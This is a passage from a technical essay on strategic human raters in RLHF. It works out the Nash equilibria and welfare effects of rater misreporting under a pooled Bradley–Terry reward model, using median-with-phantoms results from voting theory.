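# Strategic raters and a shared Bradley–Terry reward model: equilibria and their welfare cost

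## How pooled comparisons make raters into players in a game

Developers train chatbots and other language models partly on human judgement. A rater (many papers write "labeller" or "annotator") reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the response she thinks is better. The developer uses many of these labels to fit a reward model, a function that assigns every response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

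Usually one reward model serves all the raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the consequences. Fitting the model is ordinary statistical estimation when raters agree, but when they disagree, the fit also determines how much each rater's judgement counts. A rater who understands this may ask which labels would serve her best. The answer depends on the labels of the other raters, who may be asking the same question, and game theory studies this kind of mutual dependence.

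Most reward models rest on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives response A a score r(A) and response B a score r(B), and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. A win probability p corresponds to a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p, so a response that wins three comparisons in four leads by log 3, or about 1.10. The gap is very sensitive to p near certainty. Raising p from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

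Ernst Zermelo used the model to rate chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Statisticians therefore fix the scores by a convention, such as requiring them to sum to zero.

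### What the fit takes from each rater

Write W(A, B) for the number of times that any rater preferred A to B, and N(A, B) for the number of times that raters compared the two at all. The pooled fit is the set of scores that maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σ W(A, B) · log σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses. Nothing in this expression records who gave which label. At the maximum the derivative with respect to each score is zero, and since the derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), the condition for response A simplifies to

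Σ W(A, B) = Σ N(A, B) · σ(r(A) − r(B)),

with both sums now running over A's opponents B. On the left stands the number of comparisons that A won. On the right stands the number that the fitted model expects A to win. The pooled fit is therefore the set of scores under which every response's expected wins equal its observed wins.

If the list of comparisons is fixed and every response has its own score, a rater can affect the fitted scores only by changing each response's total number of wins. In an example from Hamilton and colleagues, one rater marks A over B, B over C and C over A, and another marks all three the other way round. Each rater adds one win to every response, so they have the same effect on the scores. In *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) write the derivative of the log-likelihood as a sum with one term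 per rater. The fitted scores are those at which these terms sum to zero.

Real reward models are neural networks, which score responses they have never seen and cannot set each response's score independently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats a tractable version in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Observed and expected wins must still balance, but now for each feature, with each comparison weighted by how much its two responses differ in that feature. A rater can then influence the scores in fewer independent ways, and each of her labels also changes the scores of responses she never saw.

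With a single pair of responses the condition has a solution in closed form. Let each of n raters label the pair equally often, let rater i mark A as the winner in a share x_i of her comparisons, and let x̄ be the average of these shares. The fitted gap is

g = log(x̄ / (1 − x̄)).

If three raters report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the gap is 0.41. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the average falls to 0.5 and the gap falls to 0. The third rater has moved the shared score even though nobody's opinion of the responses has changed.

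### What a rater can report, and what she may want

Each rater's move in the game is her share x_i, a number between 0 and 1. The honest report is her win probability σ(t_i), where t_i is her reward gap between A and B. Treating reports as continuous assumes that each rater labels enough comparisons to come close to any share she chooses. The game also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons, so raters can act strategically only through their labels. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that contributors who know the aggregation rule can gain by choosing which comparisons to supply as well as how to label them.

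Two papers model strategic raters with different goals. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), each rater submits a number between 0 and 1 for every pair, the system averages the numbers, and each rater wants to pull the average towards her own preference. This makes her a target rater, who wants the fitted reward gap to equal her own and is worse off the further it is from hers in either direction. Hao and Duan describe this motive in words, but their formal payoff is the total weight that the system gives a rater over many rounds. Under plain averaging, all weights stay at one, so by that formula no report would change a rater's payoff. We can therefore learn little from their theorems about how target raters affect an average, although their account of the motive is the natural starting point.

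Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that raters care about what the finished system does. They present this as the more realistic motive, since people have little interest in an intermediate estimate. Their rater is a policy rater (a "policy" is the trained model's way of choosing responses), and her payoff is the average score of the model's responses on her own reward function. She misreports by labelling as though she had a different reward function.

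The choice between the two motives changes the game a good deal, and one pair of responses is enough to see it. The standard training step, as Halpern and colleagues set it out, multiplies the original model's probability of giving a response y by e^(β·r(y)) and rescales, where β measures how hard training pushes. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A with probability σ(βg). A policy rater with own gap t then has the payoff

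r_i(B) + t · σ(βg),

which rises with g for as long as t is positive. She wants the gap as large as she can make it, however slight her own preference. A rater who honestly prefers A 55% of the time and one who prefers it 99% of the time will make the same report, namely A every time, and neither needs to know what anyone else is doing. A target rater has to know. Suppose she and one other rater label the pair, and her own win probability is 0.7. If the other reports 0.5, she hits her target by reporting 0.9. If the other reports 0.8, she hits it by reporting 0.6, which understates her preference.

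Kleine Buening and colleagues are more convincing about ordinary users, but the target rater is more realistic than she seems. Developers maximise reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model, partly because a reward model becomes unreliable when training pushes too hard against it. A rater might want the same compromise, with her own reward in place of the fitted one. Her ideal policy is then the one the developer would produce from her reward function. On a single pair, she wants the fitted reward gap to equal her own, and her payoff falls as the fitted gap moves away in either direction. She is therefore a target rater who cares about outcomes as a policy rater does. This follows directly from the training formula, and it means that the two goals differ mainly in whether the rater also wants a penalty for straying from the original model.

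With more than two responses, what a policy rater wants also depends on how developers use the fitted scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that is given pairs of options and chooses from each pair with the fitted win probability. They prove that if the mix of pairs is the same in use as in training, the pooled fit has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing one rater at random for each pair and copying her label. A rater's payoff is then linear in her own labels, and she does best to mark the option she prefers in every pair, whatever the others report. When β is very large, by contrast, the trained model almost always gives the top-scoring response, so a small change in the win totals either does nothing or replaces the winner, much as in an election.

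### Best replies, equilibria and the price of anarchy

A rater's best reply is the report that serves her best, given what all the others report. In the example above, 0.9 is the target rater's best reply to 0.5. A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports in which each is a best reply to the rest. It is pure if no rater chooses her report at random. A rater who marks A in 70% of comparisons is still making a single report, 0.7. She would be randomising if, for example, she tossed a coin to decide between reporting 0.7 and reporting 1.

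Under some aggregation rules, raters don't need to reason about what others will do. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. On a single pair, the pooled fit is not strategyproof for either kind of rater, except in special cases. One exception is for policy raters who never hesitate. A rater whose honest label is always her favourite cannot exaggerate her preference, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the pooled fit becomes strategyproof as honest labels approach this limit.

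An equilibrium can be bad for every rater. The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium is by dividing the raters' total loss there by their total loss under a benchmark. If the losses add up to 6 in the worst equilibrium and 4 under the benchmark, the price of anarchy is 1.5. This ratio is meaningful only if the benchmark is stated. It cannot fall below 1 when the benchmark is the best possible outcome, but it can when the benchmark is the outcome of honest labels, because honest labels can lead to a larger total loss than the worst equilibrium.

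### What honest labels would give

Honest pooling is the pooled fit when every rater's labels follow her own true win probabilities, and it is the obvious baseline for judging strategic behaviour. The fit depends only on the pooled share of wins, which under honest labels is the average of the raters' probabilities, not of their rewards. For example, if one rater has a reward gap of 6 in favour of A and two raters have gaps of 2 in favour of B, their rewards average to a gap of 0.67 in favour of A. But their probabilities of choosing A are 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, which average to 0.412, so the fitted gap is 0.36 in favour of B. The strength of the first rater's preference has almost no effect because her probability of choosing A is already close to 1.

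Suppose there are more than two responses and raters compare every pair equally often. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, the first-order condition makes each response's win total the same increasing function of its fitted score, so responses with more wins have higher scores. This is the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought this old statistical result to RLHF, where a reward model that can score each response freely ranks responses by Borda count.

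A small example shows how much information the fit loses. Three raters rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and all five label without noise.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A wins 60% of the labels against each rival. But B never loses to C, so B has the most total wins and gets the highest score. The fitted model matches every total but gets every pairwise win rate wrong. It predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, against 60% in the data, and offsets this by predicting too many wins for A over C.

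No set of scores could match the pairs in this example, and the same problem arises more generally. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. They also prove that, with three or more raters drawn from a standard model of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The pooled fit still returns scores when there is a cycle. If three responses form a perfectly even cycle, it gives all three the same score, for the same reason that the two circular raters were interchangeable.

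Voting theorists have long known that voters under Borda count can gain by misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can too. A supporter of A in the table could mark C over B, against her real opinion, to lower B's total. This shows that raters have an incentive to misreport, but working out the scores once every rater acts on it requires finding the equilibrium. The Borda reading depends on the developer keeping individual labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines first replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, and the fit then ranks responses by the number of pairwise majorities they win, which is Copeland's rule.

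Many economists would instead compare the outcome with the policy that has the highest mean reward across raters, which is the benchmark Kleine Buening and colleagues adopt. Honest pooling can fall far short of this benchmark. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Those users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the poorer minority, so providing it gives a higher mean reward. But most of the labels favour omitting it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Under mild conditions, honest pooling does rank responses by mean reward if raters' departures from the average reward follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses.

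Better statistical methods cannot, in general, recover the mean reward from anonymous comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with two raters, two responses and unlimited data, every such method can miss it by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a pooled share of 0.6 for response A may come from two raters who both choose A 60% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry gives a mean reward gap of 0.41 between the responses. The same share may come from one rater who chooses A 99.99% of the time and another who chooses it 20.01% of the time, which gives a mean gap of 3.9.

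Mean reward also has a weakness as a benchmark, because it requires one rater's unit of reward to be comparable with another's, and comparisons alone cannot establish that. Distance from honest pooling measures how much strategic labels change the outcome. They may make it better or worse, as measured by its distance from the highest mean reward.

### When there is no finite fit

The pooled fit does not always exist. If every rater always marks A over B, the average share is 1 and the formula for the gap requires the logarithm of 1/0. Widening the gap always raises the likelihood, so no finite scores maximize it. With more responses, the same thing happens whenever some group of responses never loses to the rest. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) restates the exact condition, which Zermelo and later Lester Ford found. A unique finite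 fit exists if and only if, however one divides the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten some response in the other. The condition also fails when raters have never compared the two groups, because the data then can't determine the gap between them.

In ordinary statistical work, the lack of a finite fit is a small-sample problem that a few stray labels usually fix. On a single pair, one dissenting label in a thousand keeps the fitted reward gap at 6.9. But when strategic policy raters lean the same way on a pair, even slightly, they all report 0 or all report 1, and then no finite fit exists however many labels they supply. A game needs an outcome for every set of reports, so the developer has to change how the model is fitted.

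The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues, like Procaccia and colleagues, add λ/2 times the sum of squared scores to the quantity that the fit minimises, where λ is a small positive number. The penalised problem has a unique solution, and its scores still rank responses by Borda count. Procaccia and colleagues show that the first-order condition now sets each response's observed average win rate equal to its fitted average win rate plus λ times its score. A developer can also guarantee a fit by forbidding scores beyond a fixed bound.

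On one pair, with the loss averaged over comparisons, the regularised condition becomes

x̄ = σ(g) + λg/2.

With λ at 0.01, unanimous labels for A give a gap of about 3.9, where the unpenalised fit gave no finite gap. The penalty also pulls every other gap towards zero, which gives target raters a reason to exaggerate even when they all agree. If they all have an own gap of 2, honest labels produce a fitted gap a little below 2. To reach their shared target, each must mark A slightly more often than she prefers it.

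## What equilibrium does to the reward gap between two responses

The game can be solved completely for one pair of responses. As before, each of n raters reports a share x_i of wins for A, and the fitted gap is the log-odds of the average report x̄. Rater i's own share, which is her honest report, is p_i = σ(t_i). For now, every rater supplies the same number of labels, and the fit does not penalize large scores.

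### Policy raters report their favourite every time

Since policy raters always label for their favourite, those who prefer A report 1 and those who prefer B report 0. If m of the n raters prefer A, the equilibrium average is m/n and the fitted gap is

g = log(m/(n − m)),

the log-odds of the share of raters who prefer A. Only a rater who is exactly indifferent has any choice left, and for her every report is equally good.

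In equilibrium, the reward gap does not depend on how strongly each rater prefers a response. Suppose three raters choose A 55% of the time and two choose it 5% of the time. Honest labels average 0.35 and give a gap of 0.62 in favour of B. Equilibrium labels average 0.6 and give a gap of 0.41 in favour of A. If all five raters chose A 55% of the time, honest labels would give a gap of 0.20, but the reward model would have no finite fit to strategic labels.

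These corner reports depend on what the developer lets a rater do. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a rater can feign a different reward function, but her labels keep the usual Bradley–Terry noise. A report of exactly 1 would then require an infinite reward gap, so a policy rater has no best reply, because she can always do better by feigning a larger gap. Limiting the gap she can feign gives her a best reply. With a limit of 3, she reports 0.953. A unanimous pool then produces a gap of 3, and a 60–40 split produces a gap of 0.37, slightly below the 0.41 from unrestricted reports.

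### The best reply of a target rater

A target rater wants x̄ = p_i, because the fitted gap then equals her own. Write S for the total of the other raters' reports. She needs (x_i + S)/n = p_i, so her best reply is

x_i = n·p_i − S,

or 0 if this number is negative, or 1 if it exceeds 1. When she can't reach her target, the nearest feasible average is still the best she can do. The formula holds for any payoff that falls steadily as the fitted gap moves away from her own on either side, however steeply and however unevenly. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

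The factor n makes her reply very sensitive to disagreement. If everyone else is honest and the honest average is μ, the formula becomes

x_i = p_i + n(p_i − μ).

In a pool of 100 raters with an honest average of 0.60, a rater whose own share is 0.62 would need to report 2.62 to bring the average to 0.62, so she reports the maximum, 1. She differs from the honest average by only two percentage points, but her labels are as one-sided as those of someone who always prefers the same response. She would report something between 0 and 1 only if her own share were within about 0.01 of the honest average. Hao and Duan give the everyday example of a user who gives a rating of 0 or 10 to pull an overall score towards the one she thinks is right.

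### The equilibrium average is a median

The economists Régis Renault and Alain Trannoy, who were interested in public finance, worked out what happens when everybody votes this way. French firms must pay a training tax but may choose which institutions receive it. If there are two possible recipients, the final split is the average of the firms' choices, weighted by how much tax each firm pays. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the theory, but a wish to save paperwork would also explain it.

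Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same average. With equal weights, it is

x = median of p_1, …, p_n and 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1.

The extra values are the phantoms. To derive the formula, suppose the average settles at x. If a rater whose own share is above x reported less than 1, she could bring the average closer to her target by raising her report slightly, so in equilibrium she must report 1. By the same reasoning, every rater whose own share is below x reports 0. Only a rater whose own share is exactly x can report anything in between, so if all the own shares differ, at most one rater reports something other than 0 or 1. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, prove the same pattern for a related game in which several influencers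 compete to sway one receiver.

The average, x, must also match these reports. It must be at least the fraction of raters whose own share exceeds x, since they all report 1, and at most the fraction whose own share is x or more. Both fractions fall as x rises, so only one value of x can satisfy both conditions, and the median formula gives that value.

A phantom k/n is the average when k of the n raters report 1 and the rest report 0. In Renault and Trannoy's example, four voters want 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In equilibrium, two voters report 1 and two report 0, so the outcome is the phantom 0.5, which is no voter's target.

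The equilibrium can also coincide with one rater's target. Suppose Dana, Eve and Fay have own shares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95. Their honest average is 0.683, which gives a reward gap of 0.77. The median of their shares and the phantoms 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is 0.6, Eve's own share, so the equilibrium gap is 0.41, a little over half the honest gap.

| Rater | Own share | Best reply if the others are honest | Equilibrium report |
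|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Eve | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Fay | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

Dana thinks the fitted gap is too large, and she can pull it down a long way by cutting her report from 0.5 to 0. Fay wants a larger gap but can only raise her report from 0.95 to 1. Eve gets exactly the gap she wants by overstating her preference for A, which offsets Dana. If her colleagues were honest, she would understate it instead, to offset Fay. So the direction in which a target rater misreports depends on how the other raters behave as well as on her own opinion.

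Most of what Dana and Fay think also has no effect on the equilibrium. If Fay's own share dropped to 0.61 and Dana's to 0.01, the equilibrium average would still be 0.6. Honest labels would then average 0.41, and the honest gap would move from 0.77 in favour of A to 0.38 in favour of B.

### The link to strategyproof rules

Taking the median of preferred values and a fixed set of phantoms is itself a rule, called the generalised median, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) restates his theorem that, when preferences are single-peaked, the generalised medians are exactly the strategyproof rules that treat all participants alike. A rater cannot gain by misreporting her target, because if it is below the median she can only push the median up, and if it is above the median she can only push it down.

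So a developer who asked target raters for their own shares and took the median with phantoms 0, 1/n, …, 1 would get honest answers and the same fitted gap as a developer who averages strategic labels. A result in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) helps explain the connection: under any strategyproof rule, replacing every ballot below the outcome with the lowest possible ballot, and every ballot above it with the highest, leaves the outcome unchanged. Under averaging, target raters make this replacement themselves. The paper also proves that the evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that when all voters want one extreme or the other, the outcome is the share who want the upper one.

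The two procedures are still quite different for the raters, because under averaging Eve has to know the total of the other two reports to pick 0.8.

### From averages to reward gaps

Renault and Trannoy's theorem is about averages, while the developer fits log-odds. *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes* (Yamamura, 2008) covers a much wider class of rules, those that treat voters alike, can produce every outcome in a closed interval, and respond continuously to each vote, with a higher vote always raising the outcome. Any such rule has one equilibrium outcome, the median of the voters' targets and n − 1 phantoms. The k-th phantom is the outcome when k voters report the maximum and the others report the minimum. Averaging is one such rule, and so is any continuous, strictly increasing function of the average.

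The unpenalised fit needs a little care, because its gap is infinite when the average is 0 or 1 and Yamamura's interval is bounded. But the gap rises with the average, so a rater who ranks gaps by closeness to her own has single-peaked preferences over averages too. One can solve the game in averages and take log-odds at the end. Log-odds preserve order, so the median carries over. The Bradley–Terry version of the result, which follows directly from the averaging theorem, is

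g = median of t_1, …, t_n and log(k/(n − k)) for k = 1, …, n − 1.

With three raters, the phantoms are −0.69 and 0.69. With five, they are −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39. Dana, Eve and Fay have own gaps of 0, 0.41 and 2.94, and the median of these and the two phantoms is 0.41, as before. The equilibrium gap always lies between the smallest and largest own gaps, so the developer always gets a finite fit with target raters, which is not guaranteed with policy raters.

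The penalised fit satisfies Yamamura's conditions as it stands, once reports are on the same scale as gaps. A penalty on large scores moves the phantoms but not the raters' targets, so strategic raters may cancel a light penalty by adjusting their reports. With λ = 0.01 and three raters, the phantoms move from ±0.69 to ±0.68. Eve's target is still the median, so the fitted gap is still exactly 0.41, and Eve reports 0.806 instead of 0.8. The penalty doesn't change the gap until λ reaches about 0.33, when the upper phantom has come down to Eve's target. Beyond that, a heavier penalty shrinks the gap.

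### When the preferred response changes

In the example of Dana, Eve and Fay, strategic labels shrink the gap, but A stays ahead. Strategic labels can also reverse the order. If four raters have an own share of 0.6 and a fifth has 0.05, the honest average is 0.49, so the honest gap is 0.04 in favour of B. The equilibrium average is 0.6, and the gap is 0.41 in favour of A.

The reason is again how much room each voter has to exaggerate. The dissenter's target is already close to 0, so reporting 0 lowers the average by only 0.01. The other four can offset this completely if each reports 0.75, or with any other reports that add up to 3, such as three reports of 1 and one of 0. Yamamura shows that the equilibrium reports, unlike the outcome, are guaranteed to be unique only when at most one voter's target equals the outcome.

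Whether this reversal is good or bad depends on the criterion. The four raters have own gaps of 0.41 and the dissenter has one of −2.94, so the mean is −0.26 and B is the better response by mean reward. Honest pooling narrowly favours B, but strategic labelling favours A. Strategic labelling can also make the result agree with mean reward when honest pooling does not. Suppose five raters have own shares of 0.999, 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05. Their mean gap is 0.28 in favour of A. Honest labels average 0.44 and so favour B, but the equilibrium average is 0.55, which favours A with a gap of 0.20.

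In both cases, as for every pair, the equilibrium favors the response that the majority of raters prefer. The phantoms lie symmetrically around one half, so if more than half of the raters have own shares above 0.5, more than half of the combined list lies above 0.5, and so does its median. Renault and Trannoy similarly observe that when votes have equal weights, the equilibrium is on the same side of one half as the median voter's target, and closer to one half. In Bradley–Terry terms, the fitted gap has the same sign as the median rater's own gap and is never larger in size.

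On a single pair, policy raters and target raters both rank the majority's favourite first, whereas honest pooling can favour a minority that feels strongly. The raters' motive does affect the size of the reward gap, and that difference carries through to the trained model. In the example with four raters at 0.6 and one at 0.05, policy raters would produce an average of 0.8 and a gap of 1.39, more than three times the gap target raters produce.

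Strategic labelling changes little when all raters are nearly certain, and it can cause large distortions only when some are less certain. If 51% of raters choose A 99% of the time and 49% choose it 1% of the time, the average is 0.5098 under honest labelling and 0.51 in equilibrium under either motive.

### A few strategic raters among honest ones

It would be odd if every rater in a real pool were strategic. Hossain and Shah extend the averaging result to pools in which some participants always report honestly, and they show that there is still a single equilibrium outcome. For one pair, the phantoms have a simple form. If the honest raters' reports add up to H and there are m strategic raters, the equilibrium average is the median of the m strategic raters' own shares and the m + 1 values

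H/n, (H + 1)/n, …, (H + m)/n.

The lowest and highest phantoms now matter, because the honest reports limit how far the strategic raters can move the average.

In the earlier pool of four raters at 0.6 and one at 0.05, the honest gap is 0.04 in favour of B. If only the dissenter is strategic, she reports 0, the average drops from 0.49 to 0.48, and the gap widens to 0.08. If only one of the four is strategic, she reports 1, the average rises to 0.57, and the fitted gap becomes 0.28 in favour of A. A single moderate rater can therefore reverse the ranking, even though the rater with the strongest opinion can barely change the gap. This is partly an effect of the small pool, since one rater can move the average of n reports by at most 1/n, or a tenth of a percentage point in a pool of a thousand.

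### When some raters label more than others

Rating platforms rarely get the same number of labels from everyone. If rater i supplies a fraction w_i of the labels on the pair, the pooled share is the weighted average of the reports, which is the case Renault and Trannoy treat in general. The phantoms 1/n, 2/n and so on then become the running totals of the weights, added in order from the rater with the highest own share to the one with the lowest, leaving out the last total.

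If Fay supplies 70% of the labels and Dana and Eve supply 15% each, the running totals are 0.70 and 0.85. The median of these totals and the three raters' own shares is 0.70. Fay reports 1, the other two report 0, and the reward gap is ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85. If Dana supplies the 70% instead, the totals are 0.15 and 0.30, and the median is 0.5. Dana gets the even split she wants by marking A in 29% of her comparisons, while Eve and Fay mark it every time.

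A rater gets exactly her own gap whenever her own share lies between the total weight of the raters above her and that total plus her own weight. This range is as wide as her share of the labels, so a heavier workload gives her more power. Shifting work between raters on the same side of the outcome has no effect, as Renault and Trannoy point out for voters. All the raters above the outcome submit identical labels, so it doesn't matter which of them does the labelling. A developer who gave more work to raters with particular expertise would change the fitted gap only if this moved labels from raters on one side of the outcome to raters on the other.

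### Large pools

With many raters, the weight of any single one becomes negligible, and the equilibrium condition becomes

x = the fraction of raters whose own share exceeds x.

These raters report 1 and everyone else reports 0, so the average report equals the fraction of raters who report 1. If we plot the fraction of raters whose own share exceeds each value, the curve falls from 1 to 0, and the equilibrium is where it crosses the diagonal.

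A rater in a pool of thousands can't know the exact total of the other reports, but in the limit she needs to know only whether the average will fall above or below her own share. In *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, Renault and Trannoy (2006) study voters who are unsure of one another's preferences and find that, as the population grows, the outcome approaches the same value.

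An example from Renault and Trannoy (2011), *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, shows how odd the resulting labels can look. Own shares are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 for 60% of the population and equal 0.4 for the other 40%. In a labelling pool like this, practically everyone prefers B. The honest average is 0.28, a gap of 0.94 in favour of B. The equilibrium average is 0.4, which cuts the gap to 0.41, because the 40% of raters who favour B only mildly mark A in every comparison to stop the others from pushing the gap too far. A developer who took their labels at face value would conclude that they were certain A was better, when in fact they mildly prefer B. If the same people had been policy raters, they would all have marked B every time.

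#### How far the average can move

Suppose we know only the honest average μ. Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium average must then satisfy

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ x ≤ √μ.

The upper bound holds because at least a fraction x of the raters have own shares of x or more. These raters contribute at least x² to the honest average, so μ ≥ x². The lower bound follows from the same argument with the responses swapped. At least a fraction 1 − x of the raters choose B with probability 1 − x or more, so 1 − μ ≥ (1 − x)². Renault and Trannoy state the bounds for large populations, but this argument works for any number of raters with equal weights.

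At μ = 0.5 the bounds are 0.293 and 0.707, a distance of 0.207 either way, which Renault and Trannoy describe as roughly 0.2. A reward model trained on honest labels would show no gap between the responses, while strategic labels could produce a gap of up to 0.88 in either direction. The upper extreme arises when just under 71% of the raters have an own share of 0.707 and the others always choose B. Under honest labeling, the majority's mild preference for A and the minority's firm preference for B cancel out, but in equilibrium the reward gap exactly matches the majority's own preference.

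They also say in the introduction that the shift can never exceed 0.21, whatever the honest average. This is a slip, because their own bounds allow a shift of 0.25. For example, with two raters, one indifferent and the other always choosing B, the honest average is 0.25, which gives a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of B. In equilibrium, the indifferent rater reports 1 and the other reports 0, so the average is 0.5 and the gap is zero.

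A lopsided honest average is no safer from strategic rating than an even one when we measure the change in the reward gap, as we can see by taking the log-odds of the bounds.

| Honest average | Honest gap | Possible equilibrium averages | Possible equilibrium gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.293 to 0.707 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.500 to 0.866 | 0 to 1.87 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.684 to 0.949 | 0.77 to 2.92 |
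| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.900 to 0.995 | 2.20 to 5.29 |

As the honest average approaches 1, the possible shift in probability shrinks, but the possible downward shift in the reward gap keeps growing. When the honest gap is large, strategic labels can cut it roughly in half, but they can never add much more than log 2, or 0.69. This asymmetry arises because small changes in probability move the gap a lot near certainty, and moderate raters can easily take some wins from the leading response by marking the other one. A developer whose training pushes strongly on large gaps would notice this more than one who only looks at which response is ahead.

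These are worst cases, and they need a sharply divided pool. The shift is smaller when opinions are spread smoothly. Suppose the density of own shares falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 1, so that most raters prefer B but every degree of opinion is present. The honest average is 1/3, and the equilibrium average x solves x = (1 − x)², which gives 0.382. The gap in favour of B falls from 0.69 to 0.48. Whenever the density falls steadily from 0 to 1, the equilibrium average is above the honest one, because the share of raters above each value traces a convex curve and the area under it, which is μ, can't exceed x. Raters near 0 have much less room to exaggerate than those in the middle. If the density rises steadily instead, the same reasoning puts the equilibrium average below the honest one, and the gap in favour of A shrinks.

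## When an equilibrium exists and when its outcome is unique

The formula for a single pair works because all the reports combine into one number, and every target rater wants that number near her own. A reward model usually covers many responses, and raters may disagree about them in many ways at once. Two published proofs handle richer games, one in which the learner adds up the reports and one in which it fits a regression to them. Neither covers Bradley–Terry fitting, but the regression proof extends to it with a small change.

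### A learner that adds up the reports

In the Battling Influencers Game of Wu and colleagues, rater i reports a point x_i, which may have several coordinates, from a set X. The set is compact (bounded, and including its own edge) and convex (containing the straight line between any two of its points). The learner returns

x̂ = w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n,

where the weights are fixed and x_0 is a background point that no rater controls. Rater i has a target t_i, and her loss is the squared distance ‖x̂ − t_i‖². If X is the interval from 0 to 1, every rater has weight 1/n and there is no background term, this is the averaging game for one pair of responses.

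The proof rests on a single function of all the reports:

φ = ‖x̂‖² − 2 Σ w_i t_i·x_i.

Rater i's loss expands to ‖x̂‖² − 2t_i·x̂ + ‖t_i‖². When she alone changes her report x_i, the last term is constant and the middle term changes only through −2w_i t_i·x_i. Her loss therefore changes only through ‖x̂‖² and −2w_i t_i·x_i. These are also the only terms of φ that change, so φ changes by the same amount as her loss. Game theorists call such a function a potential.

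For example, if Dana, Eve and Fay, whose own shares are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95, are all honest, φ is −0.541. If Dana then cuts her report to 0, her squared distance from her target falls by 0.033, and φ falls by the same amount to −0.575. At the equilibrium reports of 0, 0.8 and 1, φ reaches its minimum of −0.593.

Wherever φ is smallest, no rater can reduce her loss by changing her report alone, so the reports form a pure equilibrium. Such a minimum exists because φ is continuous on a compact set. Conversely, every pure equilibrium minimises φ. At an equilibrium, no rater can lower φ by changing her own report. Because φ is smooth, the first-order effect of a small joint change is the sum of the first-order effects of the individual changes, so no small joint change can lower φ to first order either. Since φ is convex, the equilibrium is therefore a global minimum.

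The potential φ contains ‖x̂‖² only once, while the raters' total loss contains it once for each rater. Raters who each pursue their own target therefore minimise φ together, rather than their total loss.

Two more of Wu and colleagues' results follow quickly. First, if a convex function has two minima, every point on the line between them is also a minimum, so the game has either one pure equilibrium or infinitely many. Second, the slope of φ in rater i's report is 2w_i(x̂ − t_i), which must be zero at an equilibrium if her report lies in the interior of X. The learned point is then her target. It can't equal two different targets, so if all the targets differ, every rater except possibly one reports a point on the boundary of X. A rater with zero weight would be an exception, since she can report anything without affecting the result. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li,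 Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the influencers paper, rules this out by requiring positive weights.

#### Why all the equilibria give the same learned point

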